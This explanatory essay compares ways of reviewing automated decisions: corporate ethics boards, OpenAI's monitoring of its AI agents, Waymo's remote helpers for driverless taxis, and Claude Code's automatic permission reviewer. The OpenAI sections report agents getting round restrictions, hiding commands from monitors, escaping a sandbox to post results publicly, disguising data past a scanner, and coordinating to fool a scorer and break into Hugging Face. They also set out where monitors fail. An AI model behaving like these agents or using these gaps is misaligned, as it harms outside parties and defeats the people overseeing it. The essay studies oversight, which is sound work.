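Microsoft has recently reorganised this work. A programme launched in 2025 gives early guidance on new capabilities that formal policy doesn't yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer. Most ordinary products go through a separate process, which handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases that year. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses their answers to send them the relevant requirements. This is quick, but it depends on accurate answers from a team that wants to launch its product. Microsoft has added quality checks partly for that reason.

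Review before release can also determine which actions users get to approve later. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, needs the user's explicit approval before it takes sensitive actions. Someone at Microsoft has to decide in advance which actions count as sensitive. If they miss one, the agent will take that action without asking the user.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

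Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018, with outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon followed its advice at first. In 2019, the board recommended against putting facial recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being.

Axon later asked the board about a drone armed with a Taser. The members spent about a year on the question and considered a limited trial in which police would use the drone when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 they voted eight to four against it. This is how advance review is supposed to work, since the drone didn't exist as a product and the board had time to examine a specific proposal.

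On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had rejected, and the board hadn't had a chance to review it properly. Members had urged the company not to announce it. Within four days of the announcement, nine of the 12 members had decided to resign and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had paused the project.

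The board's vote didn't stop Axon's announcement, but the public row probably helped to stop the project, though other critics were also attacking the plan. A board can use mass resignation as pressure only once, and the members who left could no longer review the company's next product.

Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the old board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. Axon described the trial as early research. Facial recognition has improved since 2019, so changing the policy isn't necessarily wrong, but the board's advice did not settle the matter permanently.

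### Ruling on a policy and ruling on an action

A review board can rule on an action, using the facts of that case to decide what happens in it, or on a policy, which changes how people or programs handle later cases whose facts nobody knows yet. The Oversight Board does both, but its rulings on posts concern actions that Meta has already taken.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Microsoft's sensitive uses review | Axon's former ethics board |
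|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Past decisions on posts and accounts, and some policies | Products and uses, mostly before release | Products in development |
| Trigger | A user's appeal or a question from Meta | An employee's report | A question from Axon |
| Review time | 90 days, or 2 to 30 days if urgent | Unclear | About a year for the drone |
| Uptake | Rulings bind; Meta has demonstrably carried out 19% of recommendations | Unclear | Axon accepted the 2019 advice and overrode the 2022 vote |
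| What it has changed | Individual posts and some rules for millions of users | Some refused projects and restricted products | Delayed facial recognition; helped to stop the drone |

The main argument for reviewing policies is scale. A policy is a rule set in advance, like a do-not-resuscitate order, but it can cover millions of people. A board can spend three months reviewing it, hear from the public and still finish before nearly all the decisions it will govern. For example, once Microsoft stops selling software that infers emotions, nobody has to review the individual inferences that software would have made.

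Individual review is possible for some large caseloads. Spending an hour on each appeal that reached the Oversight Board in 2024 would take about 280 full-time staff, which Meta could easily afford. But these appeals cover a tiny share of the decisions Meta makes about posts, and most of those decisions take effect before any person sees them.

A good policy also doesn't help users if the company misapplies it. A 2026 summary decision by the Oversight Board covered five posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs, although the users were describing themselves or using the words positively. Meta reversed its decisions when it reviewed the posts again, so the immediate problem was a failure to recognise context. A slow board can find such errors in a sample and recommend better enforcement, but only a reviewer who sees a post before Meta removes it can prevent them.

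Critics of these boards also object that the company controls too much of the process. Meta decides whether to ask its board about a new policy, and Axon announced a different drone from the one its board had studied. Microsoft's reviewers may have more influence over a product because they work inside the company, but outsiders can't check how often they use that influence.

Publicity partly makes up for this lack of power by giving a company some reason to listen even when it is free to refuse. Meta has to respond publicly to the Oversight Board's recommendations, and Axon suffered when its board's objections became known. But publicity helps only if the company consults the board or outsiders learn of the plan, and a single decision that an AI agent makes in seconds on a customer's computer will rarely attract that kind of attention.

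## Monitoring of AI agents inside the companies that build them

OpenAI uses coding agents for much of its own work and has another AI model review the record of what they did. Like a hospital ethicist, this monitor assesses particular actions on the facts of the case, which company review boards rarely do. It also starts automatically. But the version OpenAI described in March 2026 assessed an agent's actions only after the agent had finished.

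### How the monitor worked in March 2026

OpenAI's monitoring system covered 99.9% of the company's internal use of coding agents. A model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session in full within about 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It graded any suspicious behaviour by severity and sent the serious cases to human reviewers, a step called escalation.

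OpenAI's monitoring mostly caught agents bypassing restrictions to finish users' tasks. Some hid commands from monitors, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage and no sign that agents had motives beyond the task.

Some cases were hard to grade. After an automated script had asked one agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began answering with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. The second explanation is more worrying, and the transcript alone may not be enough to tell which is right.

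Review at this speed can't prevent an action, because a coding agent can take hundreds of actions in half an hour. It can still limit the damage, since staff can delete an uploaded file or restore a setting. They can also use what they learn to train the next model.

### What the number of alerts can show

In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. One employee could handle the roughly seven moderate alerts a day if each took half an hour. People can review individual cases at this scale only because the monitor filters out nearly everything else. If it read 20 million sessions, it passed about one in 20,000 to a person.

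The low number could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other behaviour. This is only mildly reassuring, because the cases employees notice are probably the most obvious ones.

Checking a random sample of the sessions a monitor did not flag would help, but it could miss rare misbehaviour. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing serious, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number checked. Among 20 million sessions, that would still allow for up to 20,000 serious cases. To find out whether the monitor catches rare misbehaviour, researchers also need to plant examples and check whether it flags them.

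Another worry is that a model may be a poor judge of agents that run on the same model or a closely related one. OpenAI replied that it checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

The figures also cover only coding work. OpenAI's most serious problems in 2026 came from agents in training runs and tests, so the absence of top-level alerts was not evidence about those agents.

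### Pausing a long-running model

A monitor that reviews a session only after it ends is of little use when the agent runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the workplace chat program, but the contest's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Nobody could undo the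 leak, though it seems to have done little harm.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending. It was open about this with its user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who saw only one step at a time could have approved them all.

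OpenAI paused access because of incidents like these. It credits limited, monitored use with revealing the problems, but doesn't say whether a program or a person noticed them first, or how long that took. The company published its account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue, so review can now happen before the agent has finished acting.

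OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every program the agent had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI might have rated it as more severe if it had graded actions by what the agent attempted.

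The pause passes the removal test, since without it people would have kept using the model. An OpenAI employee quoted on the blog thezvi said the company had slowed its own progress by taking down a "well loved system". The blog's author welcomed the pause but warned that repeatedly patching individual problems without finding their common cause leads to a worse one later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

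On the day OpenAI published its account of the pause, its staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The best outside reconstruction is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI models.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board in software that all the agents used. More than 50 others found it within hours, and eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

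The agents soon organised joint projects to fool the program that scored them. These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July, in which about 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and that stealing answers was secondary. Activity declined on 12 and 13 July, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to sift more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what staff knew before and after the attack comes from the company itself.

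### When could a review have stopped it?

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the board |
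| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal server | They rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
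| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and made the connection on 20 July |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and most hospital ethics consultations take far less time than that. A person reviewed the case and let the test continue. That decision probably seemed more reasonable then than it does in hindsight, because activity that resembles hacking is normal in a test of hacking. Stopping that test alone wouldn't have prevented the attack, because agents in later tests carried it out.

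The best opportunity for ethical review was probably the decision to resume testing on 7 July. Waiting would have delayed the research but put nobody at risk. The security team had closed the routes it knew about, but nobody had grasped what the agents' behaviour meant for containing them. Other employees had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders in charge didn't know about it. A good reviewer would have asked whether it was acceptable to run such agents again when outsiders might bear part of the risk. Answering that required information from other teams, and deciding faster would not have helped reviewers get it.

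Agents first extracted information from Hugging Face's internal systems about two and a half days after the new message board appeared on 8 July. A review that took a day could have been in time, but nothing triggered one because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and someone who received one on 27 June didn't stop the test.

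After the breach, only hours remained to intervene. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but it could not undo the copying. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the breach.

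### Pausing while people decide

On 27 June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI has since arranged for the most severe alerts to page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which staff can later restart. This resembles the hospital rule of attempting resuscitation unless there is an order against it, because both favour the mistake that is easier to correct.

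An agent can still do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within another 30 minutes after a monitor finds something, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. Even at half the speed estimated earlier for coding agents, one agent could take about 400 actions in that hour, and hundreds may be working together. OpenAI is therefore building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. Its customers can already have some commands checked automatically before they run.

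By October 2026, OpenAI had put four layers of automatic checks ahead of the people who respond to incidents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them: probes that read the model's internal activity, a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The company also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits ordinary internal use, which addresses part of the problem with relying on alert counts.

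In August, OpenAI also expanded coverage by requiring chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing that involves tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test that found gaps in the system as it stood on 21 July.

Monitoring may also become harder as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models. If the trend continues, the company expects to be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and a 30-minute rule does not help with misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

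### Detecting broken rules and judging what is right

Most of this monitoring detects rule-breaking. OpenAI's monitors check for behaviour such as cheating, deception, copying data out of the company, getting round security and destroying things. Most of these checks test whether the agent exceeded what its user or the company allowed, which a program can determine more quickly than whether the action was right. Such monitors would be unlikely to flag an agent that lists patients treated for depression so that a hospital can ask them for donations, because the agent is doing what its user asked.

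People make more of the ethical judgements when they design the monitoring system than when they respond to its alerts. They decide which behaviour counts as severe and how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one serious harm. These decisions set rules in advance, like the criteria for allocating ventilators, and a mistake in them affects every session. After an alert, people also have to judge how much risk to outsiders is acceptable if the agent continues, and whom to tell.

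Some of the agents in the break-in also wrote ethical objections. One called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to take part. Another hesitated because the action was probably unauthorised, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. They wrote these passages days before anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack. A monitor that passed such objections to a person could have triggered an ethical review, as a worried nurse can in a hospital, although it would miss agents that express no doubts.

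### Who decides the hard cases

When the monitor for long-running agents pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue. The user knows the task best and can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but also wants the work finished. If an agent has found an improper shortcut to a result the user badly wants, the user isn't an independent judge.

Severe alerts go to the on-call teams, who can end the experiment. Above them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, assesses risks and advises management. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. After the break-in, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause an activity, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests these powers were unclear during the incident.

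Nearly all of these people work for the company whose research a pause would delay, and Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI resumed its tests. OpenAI has sometimes stopped despite the delay. It withdrew the long-running model, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. But in both cases it acted after agents had misbehaved, when the argument for stopping was strongest.

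Outside review has so far come even later. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports of earlier cases. These reviews can change the rules for later agents. OpenAI could also show whether the 30-minute rule works by publishing how often responders let an agent continue after a severe alert, and what the agent did next.

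## Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis can get advice from a person in seconds. Hospital ethics advice usually takes a day or two, and OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to decide whether to pause an AI agent. At Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, the car's software sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks at the scene and answers. Waymo calls this remote assistance. The person only advises, as in an ethics consultation.

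### From the question to the answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describe what happens when a car reaches roadworks where the cones are in an unusual pattern.

1. The software sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. It sometimes does this even when it could safely go on without an answer, as an extra check.
2. An assignment system passes the question to a free helper with the right training. Helpers don't watch particular cars, so a request has to come from the software.
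3. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The helper confirms a fact, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a certain lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.

In one of Waymo's examples, a helper suggested a path over a private driveway, which Waymo's cars normally avoid, to let a truck through a narrow, blocked street. In another, the software waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

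The software keeps control because the scene can change while the remote helper is assessing it. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 220 feet in five seconds. The connection can also fail, and avoiding a collision takes faster reactions than a remote helper can manage.

Other companies differ in how much control they give remote helpers. May Mobility's software can also reject or delay a helper's suggestion, but Tesla lets its helpers drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

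Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, thinks Waymo's description understates what the helpers do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he calls them drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. His argument is strongest when the software can't check a helper's answer.

### A quick answer that was wrong

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic in both directions to wait. The car sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped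 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The advice came in time and the car followed it, but the advice changed the car's behavior for the worse. Without an answer, the car would probably have waited longer. The software's ability to reject advice didn't help, because it had requested advice on the fact it was unsure of.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies, cites this case as a reason to doubt that cars will ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that the helper lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither seems likely, because the helper was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have hidden the bus's stop arms, which were still out when the car moved off. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake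 wasn't unique to remote helpers.

### How many questions, and how many people to answer them

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their vehicles request remote help. Waymo published other figures in its letter and in *Advice, not control* (2026).

| Measure | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Helpers on duty at any time | About 70 |
| Location of helpers | About half in the US, half in the Philippines |
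| Cars | About 3,000 |
| Paid rides a week | More than 400,000 |
| Distance driven a week | More than 4 million miles |
| Median one-way signal delay | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Average time from request to advice | "A matter of seconds" |
| Requests per ride or mile | Undisclosed |

There are about 43 cars for each helper on duty, so the helpers can't be driving them all. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or just under two minutes per ride. That is an upper limit, since it includes idle time and simple jobs such as checking whether a car is clean. But it would still be enough time for several 20-second questions on every ride.

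Waymo argues that the number of requests means little, because its software resolves the vast majority before a person answers. If so, it would be more useful to know how often a person's answer changes what the car does. Markey also asked for that figure, but Waymo didn't provide it. Without it, nobody outside the company can apply the removal test to remote assistance.

Signal delay is another concern in Markey's report. Average delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the report found no research that sets a limit for remote advice. Using a helper in the Philippines adds about a fifth of a second to the signal's round trip. The time a helper takes to become free and understand the scene matters far more.

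### Stopping to wait

A driverless vehicle can often gain time for review by stopping. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Markey that if no helper responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over if they lose a stable connection. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, more commonly known as a safe stop.

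A safe stop allows more time for review. A car approaching the cones has only a few seconds to choose a lane. Once it has stopped, the helper can take a minute to work out what the cones mean, and usually the worst result is an annoyed passenger and some traffic. The Miami doctors who treated the man with the tattoo also gained time by giving treatments they could stop later.

This works only if the car can reach a safe place without advice and can stay there without doing much harm. A car can wait all night in a parking bay, but not in front of an ambulance.

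### When pulling over caused the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then part of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then started to pull the car over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

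Engineers at Exponent, a consulting firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. But this car had a person underneath it and should have stayed where it was.

Cruise's software was applying a rule set in advance, and the rule failed because the software couldn't detect the woman under the car and so couldn't determine when the rule applied. A nurse following a do-not-resuscitate order knows when it applies because she can tell that a heart has stopped.

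Remote assistance as fast as Waymo's might not have saved her from being dragged. At the car's speed, moving 20 feet takes only a few seconds, so a helper would have needed to understand the scene and respond almost immediately. A better remedy was to keep the car still until someone had checked the scene. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a crash like this one.

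Waymo told Markey that its software is built to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a helper has confirmed it. That sounds like the rule that failed at Cruise. But a later Waymo crash in Santa Monica, California, went differently, according to the NTSB. A car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked, hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The student walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A helper called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, so a person had the chance to check before it moved. Perhaps Waymo's software treats collisions with pedestrians as a separate case.

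### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but the software sometimes sends a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the requests came in faster than helpers could answer them.

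According to Waymo's 2026 filing with California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed around noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote help rose far above their usual level and responses slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for remote help. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

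Soon after the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated about what had gone wrong in a piece published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology. One possibility he raised was that the helpers could still reach the cars but the software rejected all their suggestions. Waymo's account suggests that the backlog was the cause instead. The possibility still matters because a car that can reject advice could remain stuck after receiving it.

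### Why a small rise in requests can cause a long wait

The simplest model of a queue has one helper, requests that arrive at random, and handling times that vary. If the helper can handle *μ* requests an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from sending a request to getting the finished answer is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

Suppose a helper can handle 60 requests an hour. If 50 requests arrive each hour, the average time to resolve one, including the wait, is 6 minutes. If 57 arrive, it is 20 minutes. A 14% rise in requests more than triples the time, even though the helper works just as fast.

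Requests come in clusters, and the helper needs spare time to catch up after each one. At 50 requests an hour, the helper has ten spare minutes. At 57, the helper has only three, so the next cluster often arrives before the last one has cleared. On average, five requests are waiting or in progress at the lower rate and 19 at the higher.

The formula works only while *λ* is smaller than *μ*. If 90 requests an hour arrive for a helper who can handle 60, the backlog grows by 30 every hour. After one hour, a new request waits about half an hour, and the wait keeps growing until fewer requests arrive or more helpers join.

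Waymo's helpers share their work, so ordinary waits are much shorter than this model predicts. When one helper is busy with a hard case, another can take the next request. But sharing helps less when requests have a common cause, such as a power cut that makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. Stalled cars may then block others and prompt more requests.

### Who paid for the waiting

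Waiting protected people in the junctions, but it also obstructed emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that was sent out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a disabled Waymo car. Staff called the company's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

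The hotline also had a queue. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Requests for confirmation don't explain every problem. A Waymo car got in firefighters' way at the electrical substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

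Waymo can shorten a queue for remote help by adding helpers or by having its cars send fewer requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told city supervisors the company can add helpers as demand requires. But the main changes after the power cut reduced the number of requests. Waymo can now mark an area as having no power, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark signals, and a sudden rise in confirmation requests triggers an internal alert.

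Marking the area replaces many individual reviews with one advance rule. This is probably the right choice if helpers nearly always confirmed that the car could go, but it removes a useful check if they often told the car to wait. Waymo didn't report how often helpers told cars to wait in its accounts of the power cut.

California updated its rules on driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California State Assembly, 2026). Companies must respond to emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, and local officials can issue electronic orders to keep vehicles out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The first rule is meant to shorten hotline waits, and the second lets officials clear a street without waiting for a remote helper to deal with each car.

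The problem could grow with the fleet. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and aims for 20,000. At the February staffing ratio, a fleet that size would need about 465 helpers on duty. Even that many could fall behind in a citywide emergency unless each car sent fewer questions.

### Traffic questions and ethical choices

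Waymo's remote helpers can answer narrow questions in seconds, such as whether a lane is closed or a bus has its lights on. This is much easier than making an ethical judgement that quickly. The answers can affect someone's safety, but the helper doesn't have to decide whose safety comes first.

People made most of the ethical choices when they designed the system, including how certain the software must be before the car crosses a junction and whether the car should block a lane when the software is unsure. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment. When there were only a few cars, the checks caused little delay for other road users. When a power cut affected hundreds of cars at once, the checks helped to hold up traffic across part of a city. A helper responding to one car's request could not reconsider the policy.

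In 2017, a German government ethics commission said that driving software must not choose between potential crash victims by characteristics such as age or sex. In 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a route-planning method that estimates the risk each possible path would impose on everyone nearby and weighs those risks according to a set of principles. The software can apply such principles many times a second, but people have to choose them before the car sets off.

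## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent can wait for a decision more easily than a driverless taxi can, because delaying a command rarely gets in anyone's way. A reviewer can therefore take as long as necessary. The main difficulty is that an agent may need so many decisions that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to leave these decisions to its users, but since August 2026 a second AI model has made most of them by default.

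### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt is an agent's request for its user to approve one action before it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode shows prompts before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or use the network. The action can't run until the user answers, so the review always comes in time, but its value depends on how well the user judges the action.

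Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face dozens or hundreds of prompts stop paying attention. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

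The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. If one command in 100 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, which is more than users do. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. The rise since then could mean that users became less careful or that the agent improved. To tell which, researchers need commands that they already know should be approved or refused.

### What the automatic reviewer checks

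Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026. It replaces most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a separate language model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. In August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and later versions of Claude Code extended this to every plan. However, in organisations whose accounts are set up for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, sessions start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

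Claude Code allows most file reads and most edits inside the project folder without sending them to the reviewer, because programmers can check and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

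The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also withholds the results of actions, because a web page or file could contain malicious instructions.

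OpenAI's internal monitor takes the opposite approach and reads the agent's reasoning. The two methods complement each other, since reasoning can look innocent when the action is harmful, or reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless. Withholding results also makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

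By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as running code straight from the internet, sending confidential data to outsiders, deleting cloud storage in bulk and disabling a security test. It allows the agent to install software that the project already lists and to save work to the project's own online repository.

Users can clear most blocks by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared record of changes, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few rules hold whatever the user says, including the built-in ban on leaking data. The reviewer also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push", but a limit can stop applying if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated it.

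### When the user gets control back

A block usually doesn't interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the reviewer fails to give a verdict, the action doesn't run. This is safer than OpenAI's hacking test in June, where the default was to continue.

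In one case at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this and the user decided what to do next. At OpenAI, the review came too late to stop a long-running model from making a similar mistake on GitHub.

Users can also require a prompt for particular commands, such as those that send code to a shared repository. These rules match the wording of a command, so a differently worded command with the same effect can get past them.

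### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the automatic reviewer with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

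The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out all four combinations:

| | Automatic reviewer blocked | Automatic reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had checked the commands the reviewer allowed, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 5% of the reviewer's misses, a lower rate than for all the commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands are hard for anyone to recognise. In this experiment, adding human approval to automatic review came close to failing the removal test.

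Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with fatigue, although people who approve without reading may also get through more prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Many probably never read the prompts closely or didn't understand the commands.

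The testers also had little reason to care, because they weren't protecting their own systems. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, but the study can't show how much more.

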